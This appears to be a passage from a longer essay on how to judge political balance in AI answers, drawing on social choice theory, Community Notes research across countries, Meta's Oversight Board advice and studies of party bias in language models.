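This weakness matters more because developers can also train models to raise coverage. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, rewarded small models for matching a list of reference viewpoints and for not repeating themselves. The reward for avoiding repetition is the number of distinct viewpoints in the answer divided by the total. A model that matches every viewpoint on a list of five and invents five more, all different, gets full marks on both. The reference viewpoints came from a machine and people reviewed them afterwards, so even a perfect match wouldn't prove that anyone holds them.

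Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, propose checking validity as well as coverage. An answer can be diverse, they point out, and still contain views that the relevant population doesn't support. One could measure validity as the share of views in the answer that have enough real support:

$$V = \frac{\text{supported views in the answer}}{\text{all views in the answer}}$$

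An answer with all six supported views and six invented ones has a coverage of 1 but a validity of 0.5. Measuring validity therefore penalizes padding with invented positions, but it doesn't settle what to do about the 2%, who actually hold their view. Poole-Dayan and colleagues adopt a definition under which an answer is reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree". Someone still has to decide how large a swath is significant, and whether popularity alone should admit a claim that the evidence contradicts.

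The number of views also depends on how finely the tester divides them. If a clustering algorithm splits supporters of gun rights into three similar groups, an answer that satisfies them earns three times as much credit. Weighting groups by size removes this effect, since the three groups together weigh as much as the single group would have, but it also gives small sides less protection. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) avoids clusters by comparing AI outputs with individual human responses. This method seems better suited to measuring variety than to judging one short text, which can't reflect every individual.

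### Justified representation

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups make decisions from individual preferences, has a way to admit sides by size without naming them. In 2015, Haris Aziz, Markus Brill and colleagues introduced justified representation, a requirement for electing committees. Each of $n$ voters approves of as many candidates as they like, and $k$ candidates win seats. Whenever at least $n/k$ voters all approve of the same candidate, the committee must include someone approved by at least one of those voters.

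In a text, the arguments can be treated as the candidates, and the number of arguments that fit as the number of seats. If a text has room for five arguments, any group with at least 20% of the readers is guaranteed a place, provided its members agree on at least one argument. The 15% who want vouchers for poor families have no guaranteed place in that text, but they would in one with room for seven, where the threshold falls to 14.3%. The 2% would need a text with room for fifty arguments, such as a long textbook chapter.

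Tying the threshold to length makes sense, since a short answer has to leave more out. It also deals with the Assembly's problem of a residual category, because no official has to decide in advance whether the "others" are a side. The 18 "others" are about 20% of the voting members, but that alone would not entitle them to an argument in a five-argument text. They would have a claim to one if they all approved of the same argument, perhaps that public services should come before the border question.

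A claim to be included is also weaker than a veto, because it doesn't let a group keep other groups' arguments out. A stronger version, extended justified representation, guarantees more to larger groups. If a group is big enough to claim a certain number of places, and its members all approve of at least that many of the same arguments, then at least one member must approve of that many of the chosen arguments. With seven places, a side with 45% of the readers is big enough to claim three, one with 40% two, and one with 15% one.

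For texts, the rule's main weakness is that platitudes can satisfy it. If every reader approves of the sentence "Children deserve good schools", a text containing it meets the basic requirement for every group. Seven such sentences would also meet the extended version. A tester would have to limit the candidates to arguments that people on different sides disagree about. The rule also doesn't check for truth, so a large group could use it to get a false belief included. The text could then say that the group holds the belief and add the evidence against it.

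### Where to set the threshold

Applied to the four voucher groups, the rules for admitting sides give quite different results.

| Rule | Smallest side admitted | Sides admitted |
|---|---|---|
| The two largest sides | No fixed size | The two large ones |
| 30% of the population | 30% | The two large ones |
| Justified representation, five arguments | 20% | The two large ones |
| Justified representation, seven arguments | 14.3% | The two large ones and the 15% |
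| 5%, as for parties in German federal elections | 5% | The two large ones and the 15% |
| Any group that a clustering algorithm finds | No fixed size | Possibly all four |

The 30% line comes from the LessWrong rule, which measured support within each party rather than in the whole population. Editors who rely on due weight or on the wagon wheel have no fixed number. They can therefore include a tiny group with a serious argument, but outsiders can't easily predict or check their decision. Of the numerical rules, justified representation has the best reason for its cut-off, because the number follows from the space available. The other numerical rules are easier to explain, but someone has to pick their cut-offs.

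A reasonable procedure would be to let the length of the text determine which sides count, require approval from at least half of each of those sides, and choose the passing text with the highest average approval. With room for seven arguments, Y would beat X because fewer than half of the 15% approve of X, and the 2% would have no veto. With room for only five, X would win. The writer can still mention vouchers for poor families in one sentence, though the result may seem harsh on people who want them.

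Every cut-off has the same problem with borderline cases as the 30% rule, and surveys can't measure a group's size exactly. Measuring its approval is harder still. To estimate a side's approval to within about ten percentage points, a tester needs roughly 96 of its members. A random sample would need about 640 people to include that many from a 15% side, and about 4,800 for a 2% side. Targeted recruitment would be cheaper, but the tester first has to know that the group exists and how to recognise its members.

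## When divisions cut across each other and differ by country

Recognising a group's members is harder when people belong to several groups at once. A Catholic factory worker may side with socialist workmates on wages and with Catholic employers on church schools. Whether a tester groups this worker with those employers depends on whether the tester sorts people by religion or by class.

In a 1967 essay, the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset and the political scientist Stein Rokkan traced the parties of Western Europe to four old conflicts. The building of nation states set the centre against outlying regions and the state against the church. Industrialisation then set landowners against industrialists and workers against employers. Countries went through these conflicts differently and ended up with different parties. Lipset and Rokkan thought that the party systems of the 1960s still largely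 reflected the divisions of the 1920s. A list of sides that works in one country may therefore fail in a neighbouring one. For example, public money for private schools might divide religious from secular people in one country and rich from poor in another.

Left-wing economic views also go with liberal cultural views in some countries but not in others. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti summarise the pattern in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (2025; published in *Science Advances* in 2026). In Western Europe, the main division is between parties with left-wing economics and liberal views on culture and parties with right-wing economics and authoritarian views. In most post-communist countries of Eastern Europe, left-wing economics goes with authoritarian views and free-market economics with liberal ones. Poland's Law and Justice party,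 for example, counts as right-wing but supports several economically left-wing policies.

Differences between countries can reverse the sides in a test. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used a language model to label X accounts as left or right based on their profile descriptions. In Poland, the accounts labeled left landed to the right of those labeled right on a mainly economic scale, but the two groups were in the expected order on a cultural one. A tester who identified the Polish left by asking about taxes and welfare might recruit many supporters of Law and Justice.

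### Expert surveys of parties

Both scales come from the Global Party Survey, in which specialists place each country's parties on scales that are comparable between countries. The left–right scale mostly concerns taxes, privatisation and the welfare state, and the liberal–conservative scale concerns issues such as order, tradition and abortion. Another scale, which Bouchaud and Ramaciotti call the anti-elite dimension, measures populist rhetoric, including criticism of elites and institutions.

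A tester can use such a survey before recruiting readers. If a country's parties fall in the same order on every scale, sorting readers once will probably be enough. If a party is on the left of one scale and the right of another, the tester should expect cross-cutting divisions and sort readers in more than one way.

But the specialists place parties rather than individual people, and many supporters disagree with their party. The survey also can't reveal divisions that cut across each other in a two-party system, because every scale that separates Democrats from Republicans sorts Americans into the same two groups. It misses Republicans who trust universities and Democrats who don't.

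### Whether one line fits 13 countries

Twitter's researchers used American data to develop the Community Notes equation, which places every rater on one line. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested whether that line matches the main political division elsewhere. They started with the notes and ratings X had released by March 2025, about 1.9 million notes with 135 million ratings. They left out notes and raters with too few ratings and refitted X's basic model to the remaining 1.45 million notes and 133 million ratings. They then compared the results with the politics of X users in 13 countries.

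X keeps its contributors anonymous, so the researchers couldn't look up the raters' politics. Instead, they used the politics of the people whose posts the notes were about. Raters tend to like notes that correct their opponents, so the politics of the person who wrote a post should predict which way the note leans.

To place these authors, the researchers looked at which members of parliament (MPs) each account followed, since people mostly follow politicians they agree with. They kept accounts that followed at least three MPs and had at least 25 followers. They then applied correspondence analysis, which works on a table of accounts and MPs much as principal component analysis works on a table of votes. It places accounts that follow similar MPs close together. The first dimension explains who follows whom better than any other single dimension, and the researchers treat it as the country's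 main division. They could also place accounts on the survey's scales, because they knew each party's position both on the map, from its MPs, and on the scales, from the specialists' ratings.

They measured the fit by the AUC, or area under the curve. This is the probability that, for a randomly chosen pair of accounts whose notes lean opposite ways, the accounts' political positions put them in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect match 1. With the main division as the measure of position, the AUC averaged 0.808 across the 13 countries, so this measure ordered about four in five pairs correctly.

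| AUC by country | Main division | Left–right | Anti-elite | Left–right and anti-elite together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Brazil | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| France | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| Israel | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Japan | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| United States | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

This is good evidence that the line has political meaning outside the United States. The line comes from ratings, while the main divisions come from whom people follow, and the calculations don't force the two to match.

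But the line means different things in different countries. In France it follows the left–right divide, and attitudes to elites predict little. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti single out Japan and Brazil as countries where the line has an anti-elite component, but their figures support this only weakly. Adding the anti-elite scale to the left–right scale raises the AUC from 0.73 to 0.77 in Brazil and makes no difference in Japan. Argentina would have been a better example, because attitudes to elites predict the notes' leanings there much better than left and right do.

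Brazil's main division also predicts better than the two survey scales combined, so Brazilians on X seem to disagree about something that neither scale measures. The four American figures are identical, as one would expect in a two-party system, but this doesn't show that left-right position and trust in institutions are the same thing in the United States.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti fitted a single line to the ratings from every country, and raters on the left ended up at the same end of it in all the countries they studied. The software was not set up to produce this alignment, which they attribute to people who rate notes from more than one country. Almost 60% of those who had rated a Japanese note had also rated an American one, while only 7% of those who had rated an American note had rated a Japanese one.

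American disputes thus connect raters in other countries and probably influence the positions the model assigns them. A Japanese contributor who mostly rates notes about Trump could get a position based on American politics, which the model would then use to determine whether a note about Japanese pensions has support from both sides. X's separate models for regions and groups, which the study left out, may reduce this problem.

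### Notes about elections

The most divisive subjects in each country did worst. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied four elections, comparing the notes about each one with all notes from a month before the vote to a week after it.

| Election | Share of election notes published | Share of all notes published |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
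| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

They conclude that X's rule, by design, leaves divisive posts without notes even when good notes exist. This seems right about how the rule works, but they did not check whether the unpublished election notes were accurate. Some of the gap could come from poorer notes, since people may write more carelessly when they want to win an argument.

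The size of the gap also varies by country. Election notes were less than half as likely to appear as notes in general in the United States, but about three-quarters as likely in the other three countries. A pass mark that suits texts about British politics may therefore be too high for texts about American politics. To allow for this, a tester could compare each text with others on the same dispute.

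### A second axis

In "Two Fault Lines" (September 2026), Andreou and Sirivianos investigated whether one axis is enough. They gave each rater and note a position on two axes and fitted this model to 212.9 million ratings.

An extra axis always helps a model fit the ratings it was trained on, so Andreou and Sirivianos held back 2% of the ratings and tested how well models with different numbers of axes predicted them, on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

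| Number of axes | Typical prediction error | Improvement from the last axis added |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.377 | |
| 1 | 0.309 | 0.0687 |
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.0185 |
| 3 | 0.289 | 0.0008 |

The second axis improved the predictions about a quarter as much as the first, and the third hardly improved them at all. These figures come from a later, smaller release of 55.7 million ratings, because X replaced the larger release before the researchers could finish the comparison. They tested only two axes on the larger release, where the second improved predictions by 0.015, similar to its effect on the smaller one.

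They also shuffled the ratings at random, which destroys any real pattern. The second axis then stopped improving the predictions, but it still accounted for half of the variation along the two axes. An axis can therefore account for much of the variation without reflecting a real pattern. The second line that Stray and colleagues found in their participants' answers would be more convincing if it passed a similar prediction test.

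### What the second axis measures

Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the first axis as left against right and the second as trust in institutions. Notes about immigration, elections and guns divide raters almost entirely along the first axis. Notes about Ukraine and about Israel and Gaza divide them about as much along the second axis as the first. Notes about COVID and Ukraine lie furthest from the centre of the second axis, and the researchers suggest that the division on these two topics is between people who accept the mainstream or scientific view and those sceptical of it.

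They say the label is their own interpretation, because they have no data on what the raters think of institutions. Part of the axis may reflect where raters live or what language they speak. Among active raters, X's groupings by region, country or language explain 7.1% of the variation on the second axis and 3.9% on the first.

Active raters form two camps on the first axis but spread out smoothly along the second. The four-group example at the start therefore oversimplified by dividing readers into trusting and distrusting. A tester who wants two sides on trust has to choose a cut-off, and people just either side of it will differ little.

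The researchers then tested whether the second axis reflects a lasting viewpoint or just the subjects the notes cover. They removed all the notes they had identified as about COVID or Ukraine and estimated each rater's position on both axes from eight other topics. Keeping those positions fixed, they used half of the ratings on the COVID and Ukraine notes to place those notes, and predicted the other half.

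| Prediction error | No axes | First axis only | Both axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID notes | 0.384 | 0.335 | 0.271 |
| Ukraine notes | 0.383 | 0.352 | 0.282 |

On both topics, the second axis improved the predictions more than the first. So the way people rate notes about guns or the climate helps predict how they will rate a note about vaccines, even after accounting for their place on the first axis. This is the best evidence in the study that a second viewpoint exists. It is weaker evidence about what that viewpoint is, because the second axis in this test correlated only weakly, and equally, with both axes of the main model (about 0.26 in size).

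### When left and right agree and X still doesn't publish

Andreou and Sirivianos examined notes with at least 100 ratings and selected the 20% that divided left and right least. Within that group, X had published 71.5% of the notes that also divided raters least on the second axis, but only 11.7% of those that divided raters most on that axis.

Andreou and Sirivianos point out that X does not necessarily reject these notes because its model has only one axis. The notes' average helpfulness score falls as disagreement on the second axis grows, by about the same amount in both models (from 0.79 to 0.58 with one axis, and from 0.80 to 0.56 with two). X's rule depends on that score, so a two-axis model under the present rule would not publish these notes either. Some of them may simply be less helpful.

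The one-axis model doesn't show why the score is low, because it treats a note that people at one end of the second axis support much like a note that nobody likes very much. This matters for revision. A text that nobody likes may need rewriting from scratch, while one that only readers who trust official sources accept may just need other kinds of evidence.

These results are compatible with the good fit that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found in 13 countries, because a single line can capture each country's largest division and still miss the next largest. In their data, about one in five pairs of accounts came out in the wrong order. Chance and rough measurement must explain many of these errors, but a second division would also produce some.

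A one-axis model captures very little of the second division. Andreou and Sirivianos found that a note's distance from the centre of the second axis explains only about 2% of the variation in how divisive the note looks on a single axis. A single axis will show hostility to elites if that is a country's main division, as it may be in Argentina, but a tester who uses one will probably miss it if it comes second.

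### Agreement on both axes or on either

Andreou and Sirivianos leave open whether a rule with two axes should require a text to win over both sides on both axes or on just one. Suppose left and right each contain equal numbers of trusting and distrusting readers, and a text passes on an axis if at least half of each side approves.

| Invented text | Left | Right | Trusting | Distrusting | Least satisfied of the four groups |
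|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 90% | 30% | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| L | 60% | 60% | 90% | 30% | 30% |
| M | 85% | 55% | 85% | 55% | 40% |
| N | 70% | 60% | 70% | 60% | 55% |

If agreement on either axis is enough, all four texts pass. Text K passes even though seven in ten readers on the right don't approve of it, because trusting and distrusting readers like it equally well. This rule is too weak for an endorsement test, since a party pamphlet could pass if some other division cut across the parties. It would also change Community Notes a great deal. X now publishes fewer than one in 200 of the notes with at least 50 ratings that divide left and right but not the two ends of the second axis.

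Requiring agreement on both axes leaves M and N. But M has a fault that neither axis shows by itself, because only 40% of distrusting readers on the right approve of it. In a two-axis model, the disapproval from each axis adds up. If $q$ is a text's average approval and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are its leanings on the two axes, approval in the least satisfied group is

$$q - |v_1| - |v_2|$$

For M this is 70 − 15 − 15 = 40. Only N satisfies all four groups.

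Each added axis would subtract another term, so a sensible compromise is to require agreement only across the axes along which the topic divides people. Approval from left and right would be enough for a text about immigration, but a text about the war in Ukraine should need approval from all four groups.

Another difficulty is that the ratings don't fix the direction of inferred axes. They show how raters are arranged on a two-dimensional map, but rotating the map around its centre changes none of the predictions. Andreou and Sirivianos rotate it so that the first axis covers as much of the variation among notes as possible, and other researchers could choose a different rotation.

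Suppose a note leans by 0.4 on each axis, and the rule requires a leaning below 0.3 on at least one. The note fails, but rotating the map by 45 degrees changes its leanings to 0.57 on one axis and 0 on the other, so it passes. A limit on the note's distance from the centre, $\sqrt{v_1^2 + v_2^2}$, gives the same result however the map is rotated. A tester who asks people about their party and their trust in institutions also avoids the problem, since the questions fix the axes.

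### Small language communities

A model with the right number of axes still needs enough people to rate each text. Greek notes appear less often than others mainly because few people rate them. For ten language groups, Andreou and Sirivianos estimated how many notes X would have published if each group's notes had received as many ratings as notes in general. The table shows the four smallest groups.

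| Language | Notes | Median ratings per note | Share published | Adjusted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 12,652 | 18 | 12.2% | 18.4% |
| Hindi | 2,540 | 31 | 8.4% | 9.3% |
| Greek | 1,921 | 19 | 7.8% | 11.7% |
| Korean | 916 | 15 | 14.2% | 22.8% |
| All notes | 2,334,630 | 37 | 10.9% | 10.9% |

After the adjustment, only Hindi remains below the overall rate. The number of notes can't be the whole reason, because Korean has fewer and does much better. The researchers can't tell whether the topics or the raters explain the gap. They identified these languages by their scripts, so they didn't count Hindi typed in Latin letters. The adjustment is also rough, since a note may attract more ratings because X has published it.

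Greek notes also divide raters less than average on the first axis and about 50% more than average on the second. The first axis, X's main line of division, may therefore be a poor fit for what Greek contributors argue about.

Andreou and Sirivianos recommend recruiting more raters in small languages instead of lowering the pass mark. A coordinated group needs few members to control the outcome in a small community. Someone testing AI answers has an easier job than the platform X, because they can pay a hundred Greek speakers from each side to read the same text.

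### The Oversight Board's warning about shared prejudice

Meta asked its Oversight Board which countries it should leave out when it extends its version of Community Notes beyond the United States. In *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (March 2026), the Board advises "extreme caution" where the divisions that drive political violence don't fit on a single axis. It fears that two large groups who disagree about most things may share a prejudice against a minority. Their agreement on a note that targets the minority would then look like consensus between opponents, and Meta might publish the note.

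Suppose two parties each have 47.5% of the raters and a minority has the other 5%. A note hostile to the minority gets 80% approval from each party's supporters and none from the minority. The gap between the parties is zero and overall approval is 76%, so the note appears to have broad agreement.

The software may not even detect the division between majority and minority, because it looks for the line that explains the most variation in ratings. If a share $p$ of raters is on one side of a division and the two sides' average ratings differ by $g$, the division accounts for a variation of

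$$g^2\,p(1-p)$$

Total disagreement with a small minority can count for less than moderate disagreement between two halves of the population. An even split with a gap of 0.5 gives 0.0625, while a 5% minority with the maximum gap of 1 from everyone else gives 0.0475.

The Board has little direct evidence that this happens. A group of South Asian organisations gave it some examples of notes on X that favoured the majority in India, where religion, caste, language and ethnicity overlap in complicated ways. The Board admits that it can't tell how common the problem is. Some experts told the Board that the algorithm is only meant to find limited areas of agreement, which can be useful even if the algorithm misses some divisions. That defence is reasonable for a note correcting a fake photograph, but much weaker for a note about a minority group.

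If an endorsement test uses a text about a particular group, the tester should count that group as a side, whatever its size. Its members needn't have a veto, but the tester should report their approval separately.

The Board's experts saw no technical reason the software could not use several axes. One of them warned that the axis it learns may not be political. If contributors in some country mostly disagree about memes or a football star, the software will sort them by that. The Board adds that the word "helpful" may mean slightly different things in translation, and that Meta should wait where it can't support the languages people use.

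Meta promised to consider the Board's criteria in *Community Notes PAO*, its June 2026 reply to the policy advisory opinion, and described this as implementing the advice "in part". The reply doesn't mention using more than one axis. According to the Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026), Meta's tests in Latin America began on 9 September. They include Argentina, where left and right were a poor guide to how users were divided on X, but not Brazil.

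Clubic's *Meta teste les Community Notes en Amérique latine* reports that the Board had asked for a report on the risks in each country before any full launch and had not received one. Fact-checkers quoted in Engadget's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* say that Nicaragua and Venezuela are among the places the Board had in mind when it urged caution.

The public can't see any notes during the tests, so they are a good time for Meta to check its sides. Before it publishes any notes, Meta could ask volunteers in each country about their party, region and religion, and find out which of these its line reflects.

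### Tests of AI models on parties elsewhere

Most tests of political bias in AI models so far concern American parties. OpenAI has suggested that the kinds of bias it measures are consistent across regions, but the sides could still differ from country to country.

Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Western Politics*, gave six models pairs of sentences that differed only in the party or leader they named, and asked which sentence was more plausible. In the American pairs about parties, the models chose the Democrats for positive statements 600 times and the Republicans 48 times. For negative statements, the figures were 43 and 580. In India, the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) received both the most positive and the most negative associations.

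A forced choice exaggerates small preferences, because a model that rates one sentence as slightly more plausible may pick it every time. The models, such as GPT-4.1, are also old now. But the Indian result shows why a single score for each party can mislead. Strong praise and strong criticism of the BJP could cancel out and make the models look indifferent to it. The result may also reflect how well known the BJP is more than how much the models favour it, since their training data probably contains more about the BJP than about its rivals.

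Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, compared families of parties instead of two sides. They measured how well ten models predicted the words in party programmes and parliamentary speeches in 37 languages. For programmes in ten of the languages, they ranked five party families from 0 (hardest to predict) to 4 (easiest). If a model predicted all five equally well, each would have an average rank of 2.

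| Party family | Average score over the ten models |
|---|---|
| Social democratic | 3.1 |
| Conservative | 2.6 |
| Socialist and other left | 1.9 |
| Liberal | 1.8 |
| Nationalist and radical right | 0.6 |

Merging these families into two sides would hide the difference between conservatives and nationalists. The left would average 2.5 (the first and third rows) and the right 1.6 (the second and last), so the models would seem to favour the left. Yet conservative parties do better than the socialists and the liberals, and the right's average is low only because of the nationalists. A developer who responded by making a model friendlier to conservatives would be helping the wrong party family.

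A model that finds a nationalist's choice of words surprising may still summarise the argument well, so lower predictability doesn't necessarily mean unfair treatment. But Lerner and Yvon found that models also tended to translate a party's speeches worse when those speeches were harder to predict, so the difference can affect what readers see. Training the models to follow instructions changed the pattern very little. Lerner and Yvon tested fairly small open models, and the leading ones may do better.

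### Readers abroad and disputes between nations

Suppose a reader in Warsaw asks an AI model whether American states should offer school vouchers. American supporters and opponents are the people who can tell whether the answer leaves out part of their case. For the same reason, British viewers would have been poor judges of the BBC's coverage of American gun control. Polish readers can judge whether the answer is clear and whether it assumes knowledge they don't have, so the tester could ask them about both separately.

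If the same reader asks whether Poland should introduce vouchers, the sides should be Polish. The tester shouldn't simply look for Polish versions of Democrats and Republicans, because in Poland the dispute might be mainly about the role of the church.

A policy can also affect people abroad who have no part in the domestic debate. An answer about whether American tariffs raise prices in American shops can leave out Mexican exporters, but they are a side if the question is whether the tariffs are fair.

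In a dispute between nations, the nations are the obvious sides, but one may have far more raters than the other. Andreou and Sirivianos counted about 134,000 Turkish notes and 1,900 Greek ones. If raters were split in the same proportion, Greeks would make up about 1.4% of a joint pool, and a note about a border dispute in the Aegean could succeed without any Greek rater's approval. A tester should recruit a separate panel in each country and give the two equal weight.

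Readers in other countries can't simply act as neutral judges. In the transfer test, people's ratings of notes on unrelated topics helped predict their ratings of notes about Ukraine. This suggests that many people judge a foreign war from a viewpoint they already hold on other matters. A panel of Americans judging a dispute in the Aegean would likewise be influenced by the divisions among Americans.

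Treating each nation as one side also hides disagreement within it. Majorities in Greece and Turkey might both approve of an account of Cyprus that most Cypriots reject. The tester then has to decide whether the sides are Greece and Turkey or the Greek and Turkish Cypriots. The two Cypriot communities have the stronger claim to be the sides for a text about the island's future, because they have to live with any settlement. A history of the 1974 war should also satisfy readers in Greece and Turkey, because both countries took part.

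Surveys can fail altogether where people risk punishment for criticising their government. A panel in such a country may approve only of the official account, and the tester can't tell from its answers who privately disagrees. The tester then has to rely on positions that historians have written down and people who have left the country have checked, though those who left may differ from those who stayed.
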